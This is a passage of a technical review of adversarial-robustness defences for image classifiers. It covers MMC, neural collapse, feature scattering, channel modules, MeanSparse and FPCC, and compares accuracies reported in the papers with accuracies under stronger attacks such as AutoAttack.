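| Clean accuracy | 93.52% | 80.89% |
| Reported robust accuracy | 31.4% | 55.0% |
| APGD-CE | 89.48% | 57.07% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 0.00% | 43.50% |
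| Targeted FAB | 0.00% | 44.06% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 35.82% | 49.73% |
| All four together | 0.00% | 43.48% |

Without adversarial training, the cross-entropy attack fooled the network on only about 4% of test images, while the targeted DLR attack fooled it on all of them. This is the 89-point gap in accuracy that made APGD-CE look unreliable in the comparison of AutoAttack's four parts. The DLR loss does not use the class centres, but it is unaffected by the scale of the logits. Even its untargeted version left only 0.49% accuracy, so an attack with a suitable loss does not need to try all nine classes.

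The black-box check would have shown that the cross-entropy attack was weak, because Square Attack did much better with less information. It would not have shown that the adapted PGD attack behind the reported 31.4% was also weak, because that attack was slightly stronger than Square Attack. The adapted attack therefore improved on the standard one, but it still missed adversarial examples for almost a third of the test images.

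Pang and colleagues had a plausible reason to combine MMC with adversarial training. If an image and its attacked copy both have to lie close to the same centre, they also have to lie close to each other:

½ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² ≤ ‖z(x) − μ_y‖² + ‖z(x′) − μ_y‖²

The loss thus includes a kind of logit pairing without extra computation. But its measured robust accuracy of 43.48% is no better than the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which also had a higher clean accuracy of 87.14%. That network was much larger, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to MMC. A ResNet-18, which is closer in size, reached 43.21% robust and 83.34% clean accuracy with a faster form of adversarial training. The AutoAttack evaluation has no result for a ResNet-32 trained adversarially with cross-entropy, so MMC may still give a small benefit. Even in the original experiments, the benefit at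 this budget was only 1.1 points.

### Ordinary training produces almost the same arrangement

Soon after MMC appeared, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, reported that networks trained with plain cross-entropy tend towards a very similar geometry by themselves. They trained three types of CNN on seven image datasets and continued long after the networks had learned to classify practically every training image correctly. During this last phase, four things happened together, which they named neural collapse:

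- The last-layer features of each class's training images drew together around their mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and a cosine of −1/(L − 1) between every pair.
- The classifier's weight vector for each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The network's predictions came to match the rule of choosing the nearest class mean.

MMC prescribes this same arrangement, apart from rotation and scale. It sets the scale and reaches tight clusters more directly, but ordinary training already tends towards a similar arrangement.

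Papyan and colleagues believed that the collapse made networks more robust. For each network and dataset, they took 100 test images and used an attack called DeepFool to estimate the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as a fraction of the image's norm. Between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch, this fraction rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452. The mean is almost ten times the median, so a few combinations of network and dataset account for most of the average gain. DeepFool gives only an upper limit on the smallest such perturbation, so a rise can also mean that the attack has become less effective. The experiment did not measure robust accuracy within a fixed perturbation budget.

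### Tight clusters under attack

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested the connection more directly. They trained a VGG network and a ResNet-18 for 400 epochs, until the features had collapsed, and then perturbed the training images. The features of these images were the most tightly clustered, so any protection from the geometry should have been strongest for them.

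Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the clusters, but ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 destroyed them and reduced accuracy to 0%. Su and colleagues regrouped the attacked images by predicted class and found that the features had moved close to the direction of another class's mean, rather than scattering at random. They were usually within a few degrees of it, although the class means were 96 degrees apart. The attack had only maximised the loss for the correct class and had not aimed at any other mean. A targeted version tried to make the network label each class's images as the next class, and every attempt succeeded.

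Wide gaps and tight clusters are thus compatible with complete failure under attack.

With adversarial training, by contrast, the clean and the attacked training images both formed simplexes. The two simplexes nearly coincided, although the attacked images were more spread out. Networks trained with TRADES were also robust, but their features showed roughly ten times less collapse and did not approach a simplex. Collapse on clean images is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness.

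Su and colleagues also built nearest-centre classifiers from the earlier layers of the ordinary networks. Some of these classified about 40% of the attacked images correctly, while the full network got all of them wrong. But the attack targeted the full network's output, not these classifiers, so the 40% is their accuracy on transferred examples. Their accuracy under a direct attack may be far lower.

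The clusters do not carry over reliably to new images either. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran found in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) that collapse regularly occurs on training images but not on test images, and that more collapse can accompany worse test performance. Su and colleagues saw the same failure on test images, more severely in their adversarially trained networks than in the ordinary ones.

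### Consequences for defences trained on clean images

Long ordinary training already produces tight clusters of clean images, at least in the last layer, so a low penalty for loose clusters, or a plot of well-separated ones, is no evidence of robustness. As with the prototype loss, the defence also has to limit the stretch, which a loss computed only on clean images doesn't measure. Adding random noise during training is a weak substitute, since the collapsed networks already withstood noise. These experiments do not rule out every such defence, because Su and colleagues studied networks trained with cross-entropy. A constraint on earlier layers might also behave differently, but its designers would have to show this with a strong attack.

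Recent work draws different lessons from neural collapse. *CÆNL* (2026) uses the geometry to guide training, but concludes from Su and colleagues' findings that robustness is a separate question that needs its own tests. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) keeps adversarial training and adds a penalty that pushes the classifier's weight vectors towards a simplex, to stop common classes from crowding together the classes with few training images. A theorem in the paper links a larger angle between classes to a larger guaranteed margin, but a larger angle helps only if the stretch does not grow with it.

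Some later papers still treat the arrangement of the classes as a defence in itself. *3D-ANC* (2025) spaces class centres at equal angles to protect networks that recognise objects from 3D point clouds. *CCAR* (2026) argues that the simplex is the wrong shape because it spreads every class across all feature dimensions. CCAR instead trains the network to concentrate the features in separate blocks of dimensions, with nearly empty regions between them that are supposed to absorb perturbations. An attack like the one on MMC would test both ideas directly. It would target the feature configuration of each wrong class in turn and search for a perturbation within the budget that reaches it.

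## Feature constraints added to adversarial training (2019 to 2026): how much of the gain survives

Without adversarial training, the prototype loss and MMC had almost no robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Other methods add a feature constraint to adversarial training. A network trained this way should resist some attacks even if the constraint does nothing, so its robust accuracy alone is weak evidence that the constraint helps. The constraint's contribution is the gain in robust accuracy over the same network with adversarial training alone, measured under an attack strong enough to test both.

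### Feature scattering

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs each image separately to raise its classification loss. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) argued that these perturbations all move towards the current decision boundary and neglect other directions. They also argued that, because the perturbations depend on the correct label, the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation instead of the image, an effect called label leaking.

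Feature scattering makes its training perturbations without using the labels. It takes a batch of n images and perturbs them so that their features, taken together, move as far as possible from the features of the clean batch. The distance between the two batches is the optimal transport distance, which is the lowest cost of matching one set of points to the other:

D = min over T of Σᵢ Σⱼ T_ij · c(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

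T_ij is the weight that the matching assigns to clean image i and perturbed image j, and the weights for each image add up to 1/n. The cost c is one minus the cosine similarity of the two images' logit vectors.

Each training iteration perturbs the images by starting from a random point within the budget and taking one step of size ε that increases D. The network then trains on the perturbed images with cross-entropy and strong label smoothing (0.5). In the min-max formulation of adversarial training, the attack increases the same loss that training reduces. Because this attack increases D instead, the network does not necessarily train on the perturbations that are worst for classification.

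A batch of two images shows how much these aims can differ. Suppose matching each clean image to its own perturbed copy has costs of 0.2 and 0.3, and matching each to the other's copy has costs of 0.6 and 0.5. Pairing each image with its own copy gives the lower total cost, so D = (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25. Now suppose the images are a cat and a truck, and the perturbations swap their logits. Both labels are wrong, but D is zero because each clean image can be matched to the other's perturbed copy at zero cost. An attack that maximises D would avoid this pair of perturbations, although a defender should train against them.

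Zhang and Wang trained a WideResNet-28-10, a network with 28 layers that are ten times the standard width. It classified 90.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under 100-step PGD, its accuracy was 68.6% when the attack used cross-entropy and 60.6% when it used the margin between the largest wrong logit and the correct one. Their adversarially trained comparison network scored 44.8% and 45.4% on the same attacks. Replacing optimal transport with a fixed matching of each image to its own copy lowered accuracy under the margin attack from 60.6% to 50.6%, so treating the batch jointly seemed to matter a great deal.

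### Why a targeted attack found what the others missed

Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 36.64% with AutoAttack, 24 percentage points below the reported figure and more than seven points below that of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

| Attack | Feature scattering | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 64.42% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 59.12% | 53.10% |
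| Untargeted APGD-DLR | 48.96% | 46.03% |
| Untargeted FAB | 40.84% | 45.41% |
| Targeted FAB | 38.48% | 44.75% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 37.29% | 44.28% |
| AutoAttack | 36.64% | 44.04% |

Choosing a target class lowered the accuracy of feature scattering under the DLR loss by almost 12 points, compared with less than two for ordinary adversarial training. Croce and Hein do not explain this case, but label smoothing suggests a reason. Suppose the smoothed target gives the correct class y a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among the nine wrong classes, and the network matches it. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then

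(1/18) · Σ ∇ₓ(z_i − z_y), summed over the nine wrong classes i.

An untargeted attack thus follows the average of nine directions, each leading towards a different class. If the nine directions are equally long and at right angles to each other, moving along their average brings the image closer to any one class only a third as fast as moving directly towards that class. With a small budget, this slower progress can make the attack fail.

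The margin and DLR losses avoid the averaging by following the wrong class that currently has the largest logit. But if training has kept the wrong logits nearly equal, a small lead at the clean image poorly predicts which class the attack can reach. The targeted attack avoids this problem by trying all nine wrong classes. The results for FAB fit this account, since its untargeted version, which considers all nine decision boundaries at every step instead of relying on a single loss, came within about four points of AutoAttack.

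The original tests of feature scattering gave signs that PGD was overestimating its robustness. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, accuracy fell from 62.9% under 20 steps of PGD to 52.0% under 100, so 20 steps were clearly too few. A control network trained with the same settings, but with random noise in place of feature scattering, kept 29.9% accuracy under 20 steps and 18.3% under 100. Noise alone gives almost no protection, so label smoothing had probably made PGD less effective, as it did in the network whose gradients Naseer and colleagues masked on purpose.

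Zhang and Wang's black-box test did not reveal the problem. They transferred perturbations from an undefended network and from a second network trained with feature scattering, and accuracy stayed near 80% or above. Square Attack, which finds perturbations by querying the defended network itself, would have revealed it, because it lowered accuracy further than the white-box attack APGD-CE did.

Several related defences failed in the same way. Adversarial interpolation training fell from 68.7% to 36.45%, and sensible adversarial learning from 57.23% to 34.22%. On both, the targeted DLR attack lowered accuracy by about 12 points more than the untargeted one.

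### Triplet loss with attacked images

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, left the training attack as it was and added a penalty on the features of the images it produced. They had plotted the features of attacked images and seen them move away from the correct class and in among the images of the wrong one. Their penalty is a triplet loss, which compares three images:

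max(0, d(a′, p) − d(a′, n) + α)

The anchor a′ is an attacked image, p is a clean image of the same class, and n is a clean image of another class. The distance d between two images is one minus the absolute cosine similarity of their features in the last hidden layer. The loss is zero when a′ is closer to p than to n by at least the margin α. For example, if a′ is 0.3 from p and 0.4 from n, and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.1. It falls to zero if the distance to n grows to 0.5.

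This avoids two weaknesses of the prototype loss. A network cannot lower the penalty by scaling up its features, because d depends only on angles. The loss also reflects how much the network amplifies small changes to the image, at least for the perturbations that the training attack finds, because it penalises attacked images whose features move towards another class.

Most images of other classes are already far from the anchor, so the network learns nothing from them. Mao and colleagues therefore used the nearest image of another class in the batch, and this choice was essential. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under 20 steps of PGD.

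| Training | Clean | PGD, one start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 89.79% | 48.50% | 45.98% |
| Triplet loss, random wrong-class image | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% |
| Triplet loss, nearest wrong-class image | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% |

The triplet loss seemed to add four points when it used a random wrong-class image, but almost all of this gain disappeared when the attack had 20 starting points. Logit pairing also lost most of its advantage. The triplet loss kept most of its gain when it used the nearest wrong-class image.

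Most of the gain also survived AutoAttack. Croce and Hein measured 47.41% accuracy, compared with 44.04% for adversarial training alone, so the gain shrank from 4.8 points to 3.4. Both networks have the same architecture, and the two studies appear to have used the same adversarially trained network, because its clean accuracy is identical in both. A likely reason for the better result is that the network still trained on images chosen to raise its classification loss, and the triplet loss only changed what it learned from them.

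Adversarial training can also gain three points without the constraint. Croce and Hein tested a network from a 2020 study of overfitting in adversarial training, and it reached 53.42% robust accuracy with no feature constraint. Although that network was twice as wide, the result shows that a constraint can look useful compared with an old baseline and still do worse than well-tuned adversarial training.

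*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks remained easy to attack even when the input layer was fairly robust, so it added adversarial training at those layers. The reported robust accuracy of 53.04% similarly fell to 49.12% under AutoAttack, but this was still five points above the network of Mądry and colleagues.

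*Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) measures how similar each pair of images in a batch is in feature space, once for the clean images and once for the attacked ones, and penalises differences between the two similarity matrices. An image's features can change without penalty as long as its similarities to the other images stay the same. Like the optimal transport distance, this penalty uses the whole batch, but it only changes what the network learns from attacked images.

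### Switching channels up and down

Channel methods add a module to the network that changes the channels, also called feature maps, as they pass through. In the last layers, a channel may respond to wheels or fur, and the classifier's weights determine which classes it supports.

Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), published in 2021, is based on the observation that attacked images activate channels more evenly than clean images do. It attaches a small auxiliary classifier to a layer, uses the classifier's weights to estimate how important each channel is for the predicted class, and multiplies each channel by that importance.

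Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, doubted that CAS suppressed the right channels. They found that in an adversarially trained network, attacked images still activated many channels that count against the correct class. Their own method, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), measures the effect of each channel directly:

1. A small probe network predicts the class from the features of the layer.
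2. CIFS adds up the probe's two largest logits and computes how this sum would change if all the values in a channel rose slightly. The result is the channel's relevance g.
3. A softmax turns the relevances into multipliers, and each channel is scaled by its own.

With three channels of relevance 2, 0 and −2, the multipliers are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the last channel is almost entirely suppressed. Yan and colleagues used the two largest logits because an attack often pushes the correct class only into second place. Under 20 steps of PGD, their adversarially trained network ranked the correct class first for 46.62% of images and in the top two for 71.71%. If CIFS used only the top class, an attacker who fooled the probe would also fool the whole network.

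### An attack on the added module

An attacker can also target the module, so Yan and colleagues attacked a weighted combination of the network's final loss and the losses of the auxiliary classifiers or probes, and let the attacker choose the weights. They trained each ResNet-18 adversarially, with modules in the last two blocks of all but the baseline. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD. The baseline, which had no module, reached 44.72%.

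| What the attack targets | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 88.24% | 49.94% |
| Final output and both modules, equally weighted | 56.02% | 48.74% |
| Both modules only | 46.55% | 48.82% |
| Earlier module only | 43.22% | 52.82% |
| Later module only | 87.72% | 50.03% |

An attack on the final output made CAS look almost perfectly robust. Its accuracy under attack was higher than the 86.73% on clean images, so the attack was making some images easier to classify. When the attack targeted only the earlier module, accuracy fell by 45 points, to below that of the network without CAS. A likely cause is that CAS selects the weights of a single class. This selection is abrupt and has no useful derivative, so the gradient of the final loss does not reflect that a different selection would ruin the prediction.

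CIFS did not depend on the attacker's choice in this way. With CIFS, accuracy under the strongest version of the attack was 48.70%, four points higher than without it. But this comparison used networks from the end of training, and adversarially trained networks often lose robustness in the last epochs because they overfit. When Yan and colleagues compared each network at its best epoch, ResNet-18 had 49.76% accuracy with CIFS and 49.47% without it. The larger WideResNet-28-10 was less accurate with CIFS, at 52.03% compared with 54.17%. Most of the benefit therefore came from less overfitting, which stopping training earlier can also provide. Adding CIFS to TRADES lowered accuracy under the same attack from 48.83% to 43.65%.

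They also tested the networks from the end of training on 2,000 images, using only two of AutoAttack's attacks. The ResNet-18 had 44.00% robust accuracy without a module, 42.70% with CAS and 46.20% with CIFS.

### Separating and repairing features

Feature separation and recalibration (FSR), a 2023 method, is based on the idea that suppressed features may still contain useful information. It learns a mask that divides a layer's activations into robust and non-robust parts. The robust part passes through unchanged, while a small additional network adjusts the non-robust part to recover cues that help identify the correct class. The next layer receives both parts together.

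*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* compares CAS, CIFS and FSR with newer modules on the same ResNet-18, using each method's official code. EMFF (2025) estimates the uncertainty of features in several layers and uses the estimates to refine them. FTA2C (2026) extends FSR by bringing the features of clean and attacked images closer together. The paper's own module, A3, scales each channel down by a learned amount. During training it also scales the channels up to produce deliberately bad features, and the network learns to keep its own features far from them.

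| Added to adversarial training | PGD, 100 steps | Gain | AutoAttack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.51% | | 44.28% | |
| CAS | 48.93% | +1.42 | 43.40% | −0.88 |
| CIFS | 49.45% | +1.94 | 43.65% | −0.63 |
| FSR | 50.05% | +2.54 | 45.92% | +1.64 |
| EMFF | 49.63% | +2.12 | 45.84% | +1.56 |
| FTA2C | 50.88% | +3.37 | 45.42% | +1.14 |
| A3 | 57.01% | +9.50 | 47.28% | +3.00 |

Every module improved robustness against PGD, but under AutoAttack every gain was smaller, and CAS and CIFS reduced robustness. The loss for CAS agrees with what Yan and colleagues found, but the loss for CIFS contradicts their result with the reduced AutoAttack, perhaps because the training schedules and the attacks differed.

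The gain from FSR was also fragile. It was half a percentage point with TRADES instead of standard adversarial training, and on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10, FSR lowered robust accuracy from 23.70% to 22.28%. Differences of this size are hard to interpret because the sampling error for a single accuracy on 10,000 test images is about half a point, and accuracy would also vary between training runs.

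A3 has the largest gain, but two of the paper's own experiments suggest that most of its advantage under PGD is not real robustness. In one, the network was trained with the A3 module and then tested without it. Removing the module lowered accuracy by about eight points under PGD (from 57.01% to 48.87%), but by only about half a point under AutoAttack, a stronger attack (from 47.28% to 46.72%). Most of A3's three-point gain under AutoAttack therefore comes from how it changes the training of the other layers.

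The other experiment moved the module from the last block of the network to the first. Accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, at 47.02%, but accuracy under PGD fell to 49.48%. So a module in the last block hinders PGD in a way that has little to do with robustness. An obvious next test would be an attack that uses the features before A3 rescales them, which would bypass whatever hinders PGD.

### LAFEAT: latent features as a tool for the attacker

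The attack that broke CAS relied on a classifier supplied by the defence. *LAFEAT*, an attack from 2021, does not need the defence to supply one, because the attacker can train a classifier for any hidden layer. The attacker keeps the defended network's weights fixed and trains a small classifier to predict the label from one layer's features. PGD then searches within the budget for a perturbation that raises this classifier's loss, without using the network's real output.

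*LAFEAT* reports that perturbations computed for an inner block often changed the final label too, even in networks that had resisted ordinary PGD. The test covered seven defences, including feature scattering, adversarial interpolation training and the prototype conformity loss. Later layers build on the features they receive and could not repair those the attack had already disturbed.

The result helps to explain how a defence can resist PGD without being robust. If the last layers saturate or flatten the loss, the gradient of the final output gives the attacker little information, even though the features in earlier layers are still easy to change. A classifier attached to those earlier layers provides a more direct gradient. A flat loss surface at the output is therefore no evidence that the features are stable.

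The full attack uses the latent features along with the final output. It also uses momentum, a shrinking step size, a loss that is less prone to vanishing gradients, and several target classes. In 2021 it matched the best result on a public leaderboard of attacks on the TRADES network, with less computation than competing attacks. This kind of test is especially relevant to defences that constrain hidden layers, because it measures the stability of the features they are supposed to protect.

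### MeanSparse: flattening small variations after training

MeanSparse (2024) changes the features of a network that has already finished adversarial training. For each channel, it computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the activations. An activation z then becomes

μ if |z − μ| ≤ ασ, and z otherwise.

The constant α sets the width of the band in which the network ignores variation. The idea is that small deviations from the mean contribute little to the correct answer, but an attacker can add up their many small effects.

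Suppose the mean is 0.40 and the band extends 0.10 to either side. Activations of 0.32 and 0.47 both become 0.40, while 0.55 stays the same. If an attacker moves the 0.47 to 0.49, the output stays at 0.40 and the gradient is zero. But moving it to 0.51 takes it out of the band, and the output jumps to 0.51. The defence therefore has shattered gradients, like one that rounds pixel values.

RobustBench lists two networks with MeanSparse and gives each one's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. The lower figures come from APGD with BPDA, which is designed for shattered gradients.

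| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse raised the accuracy of both networks by more than a point. Under the adapted attack, both were less accurate than they were without it, by 0.6 and 2.1 points. MeanSparse therefore seems to have hindered the standard attack without protecting the network. Such small differences are easy to miss because the underlying networks are already robust, so breaking the addition only returns their accuracy to roughly its earlier level, whereas with MMC accuracy fell to zero.

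Another leaderboard entry failed in a similar way. It takes a network with 66.56% robust accuracy and adds a block meant to pull disturbed features back to stable points. The combination scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples computed on the original network and transferred to the combination helped reduce this to 64.20%. The original network is the ideal substitute model for a transfer attack on any defence added to it.

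### What moved the leaderboard

As of April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was the WideResNet-94-16 without MeanSparse, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255. The same network with MeanSparse ranked second by lowest known robust accuracy, followed by networks with 71.59%, 71.07% and 70.69%. MeanSparse is the only added feature constraint among these five. The other four networks were adversarially trained with very large numbers of synthetic images, and one also has a redesigned architecture.

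Comparing entries with the same architecture or the same amount of data gives a rough idea of what each contributed.

| Network | Year | Synthetic training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | none | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2021 | 1 million | 64.20% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 2021 | 100 million | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2021 | 100 million | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2021 | 100 million | 66.10% |
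| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 50 million | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 300 million | 73.71% |

The WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images had robust accuracy 13.6 points higher than the version trained without any. The training procedures also changed, so not all of this gain is due to the amount of data. The 2023 network used half as many images as its 2021 counterpart but still scored more than four points higher, which its designers attribute to a better image generator. With 100 million images, the largest of the three architectures scored 7.6 points higher than the smallest.

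Better training procedures also matter. The WideResNet-34-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy, while the best network on the leaderboard with that architecture and no additional images has 58.04%. Improved training can thus account for about 14 of the 29.7 points between the 2017 defence and the current leader, and more data and larger networks account for most of the rest. The exact division depends on which change one counts first, because a large network benefits more from additional data.

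Feature and output constraints have contributed much less where the leaderboard allows a close comparison. Hypersphere embedding, which rescales the features and the classifier's weights to a fixed length, scores 53.74% with a WideResNet-34-20, compared with 53.42% for the network from the 2020 study of overfitting, which has the same architecture. A revised version of the KL penalty used in TRADES scores 67.73% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 20 million synthetic images, compared with 67.31% for an earlier network of the same size trained on the same number of images.

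## The Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint (2024): how it works and what it reported

Hu, Ye and colleagues introduced the Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint (FPCC) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint* (IJCAI 2024). FPCC trains a network on ordinary images with random noise and, like the prototype loss and MMC, needs no adversarial examples. In their tests, it matched or beat several adversarially trained networks.

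Hu and colleagues wanted to avoid the drawbacks of existing defences. Adversarial training can overfit to the attack used in training and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Adversarial purification uses a generative model to clean each image before classification, which slows every prediction. The prototype loss and MMC create gaps between classes of clean images, but Hu and colleagues argue that these gaps adapt poorly to adversarial perturbations.

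### The feature pattern

A network's prediction depends only on the relative sizes of its logits. Hu and colleagues call the relative sizes of any layer's features its feature pattern, and propose that the patterns of hidden layers also determine the prediction.

For a convolutional layer with D channels, they first average each channel's H × W map to a single number:

x[j] = (1/(H · W)) Σ f[j, h, w], summed over all positions (h, w)

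They then subtract the mean x̄ of these D numbers and divide by their spread σ:

p[j] = (x[j] − x̄) / σ, with σ = √( (1/D) Σ (x[j] − x̄)² )

A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero. (The published formula for σ omits the square, which would make σ zero for every image. Hu and colleagues call the step z-score normalisation, so they evidently mean the standard deviation.)

Suppose a layer has four channels with averages of 4, 1, 1 and 2. Their mean is 2 and their spread is √1.5 ≈ 1.22, so the pattern is 1.63, −0.82, −0.82 and 0. Averages of 40, 10, 10 and 20 give the same pattern. Averages of 7, 4, 4 and 5 also give it, because subtracting the mean removes any constant added to all the channels.

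Scaling up a network's features therefore cannot lower a loss on the pattern, although it could lower the prototype loss. The pattern also does not record where responses occur in a map, since a map with one strong response in a corner can have the same average as a map with a weak response everywhere.

Each class has its own pattern in each constrained layer. Hu and colleagues use the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences, to measure how far an image is from its class pattern. If the class pattern is 1.5, −0.8, −0.9 and 0.2, the distance in the example is 0.13 + 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.43.

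FPCC is based on the assumption that an image gets the right label if its pattern is close enough to the pattern of its class. This holds for the logits. With ten classes, logits that favour the correct class and treat the other nine alike have a pattern of 3 for the correct class and −0.33 for each of the others. To change the label, an attacker has to close the gap of 3.33 between the correct entry and one of the others, which moves the pattern by an L1 distance of at least 3.33. Any image whose pattern is less than 3.33 from the class pattern therefore gets the right label.

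The same calculation doesn't work for a hidden layer, because later layers can use the sizes and positions that the pattern leaves out. Hu and colleagues support the assumption for hidden layers with a plot of ten features from the second-to-last layer of a VGG-16 network. The plot compares the patterns of two randomly chosen dog photographs with a class pattern averaged from ten dog images that the network had classified correctly with high confidence. The correctly classified photograph has a pattern close to the class pattern, while the misclassified one has a considerably different pattern.

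### Interfering and critical features

According to Hu and colleagues, an attack strengthens interfering features, which distract from the correct class, and weakens critical features, which support it. During training, FPCC imitates the first effect by adding random noise to the image and the second by randomly removing channels. The network has to keep the class pattern despite both.

Hu and colleagues did not measure these effects, but Yan and colleagues' earlier work on channel selection had found evidence for the first. Around 150 channels that count against the correct class responded much more strongly to attacked images than to clean ones. Yan and colleagues also found that the relative sizes of the channels' responses mattered. The most active channels were usually those with the largest weights for the correct class when that class was cars, on which the network was robust, but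 not when it was cats, on which it was less robust. However, an attacker chooses which channels to strengthen or weaken, whereas FPCC's noise and removals are random.

### Noise, missing channels and a learned pattern

Spatial-wise feature modification (SFM) adds random noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value. Despite its name, it modifies the features only indirectly, by changing the image. The noise is bounded like an adversarial perturbation, but its direction isn't chosen using a gradient. As in the linear example, this makes it far weaker than an attack with the same bound.

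Channel-wise feature selection (CFS) sets randomly chosen channels to zero. For each image and channel it draws a number b[j], which is 0 with probability γ and 1 otherwise, and multiplies the channel by it:

x̃[j] = x[j] · b[j]

The remaining features pass through the next few layers before FPCC computes the pattern. In the example layer, setting the first channel to zero gives the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. Their pattern is −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, which is 5.83 from the class pattern instead of 0.43. The later layers can learn to produce their own class pattern from whichever channels remain. If a class depended on only three channels and γ was 0.2, all three would be kept in about half of the training passes (0.8³ = 0.51). Training therefore favours spreading the evidence over more channels.

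Dropout, a standard training technique, also removes features at random, but it multiplies the remaining ones by 1/(1 − γ) to keep their average size the same. Because CFS leaves out this factor and FPCC removes nothing at test time, the sums the next layer computes from its inputs are on average 1/(1 − γ) times as large at test time as during training, or 1.25 times with γ = 0.2.

Pattern-based robustness optimisation (PRO) penalises the L1 distance between an image's pattern p and the pattern d_y of its class:

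L_PT = ‖p − d_y‖₁ = Σ |p[j] − d_y[j]|

Training adjusts the class patterns together with the network's weights. Because the loss sums absolute differences, it is lowest when each entry of the class pattern is the median across the class's images, so a few unusual images have little influence. For example, if one channel has values of 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 and 4.0, the best entry is 1.5. With a squared loss, it would be the mean, 2.0.

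PRO does not push the patterns of different classes apart. It would be zero if all images of all classes had the same pattern, so only the classification loss keeps the classes distinct. The total loss combines the two:

L = Σᵢ [ CE(xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ Σ_l ‖pᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ − d⁽ˡ⁾_yᵢ‖₁ ]

CE is the cross-entropy, i runs over the images in a batch, l runs over the constrained layers, and λ weights the pattern loss. The choice of λ has to account for the number of channels. In a layer with 512 channels, an average difference of 0.1 per channel adds 51 to the unweighted pattern loss, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.3.

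Each training step works as follows:

1. SFM adds fresh random noise to the images in the batch.
2. The images pass through the network, and CFS removes random channels at the chosen positions.
3. At each constrained layer, PRO compares every image's pattern with the current pattern of its class.
4. Gradient descent on the total loss updates the weights and the class patterns.

The trained network adds no noise, removes no channels and makes no comparison with the class patterns, so it classifies images as fast as an undefended network of the same architecture and always gives the same output for the same image. Training also avoids the extra gradient computations that adversarial training needs to generate its attacks.

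### Results on CIFAR-10

Hu and colleagues tested a WideResNet-28-10 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation budgets, 8/255 for l∞ and 0.5 for l2. The attacks included PGD, a version of PGD that averages ten gradients, and AutoPGD, which is the APGD search from AutoAttack, but not the full AutoAttack. The paper doesn't give the number of steps, the step sizes or the loss that AutoPGD used.

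The closest competitor was SCORE, an adversarial training method that Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. They argued that standard adversarial training is too strict because it trains the network to give the same class probabilities everywhere within the perturbation budget, even where the true probabilities change. SCORE replaces the KL divergence in TRADES with the squared distance between the predicted probabilities for the clean and perturbed inputs. On a ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy by two percentage points and robust accuracy by 0.3 points.

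For larger networks, SCORE also uses a million synthetic images from a generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. In the original tests, a WideResNet-28-10 trained this way reached 88.10% clean accuracy and 61.51% under AutoAttack. Hu and colleagues list 87.84% clean accuracy and 63.40% under AutoPGD, a weaker attack, which is consistent with those results.

The comparison also includes AWP, MARGIN and PROC. AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during adversarial training. MARGIN is Hu and colleagues' label for a 2020 version of adversarial training. PROC, from 2021, combines a loss on the class probabilities with constraints on the logits and uses no adversarial examples. The table gives the results for the WideResNet-28-10.

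| Training | Clean | PGD, l∞ | AutoPGD, l∞ | AutoPGD, l2 | Patch attack (PIM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.24% | 50.71% | 50.31% | 61.11% | 19.36% |
| TRADES | 84.60% | 50.71% | 50.30% | 57.50% | 25.58% |
| AWP | 84.09% | 57.68% | 57.35% | 63.44% | 31.23% |
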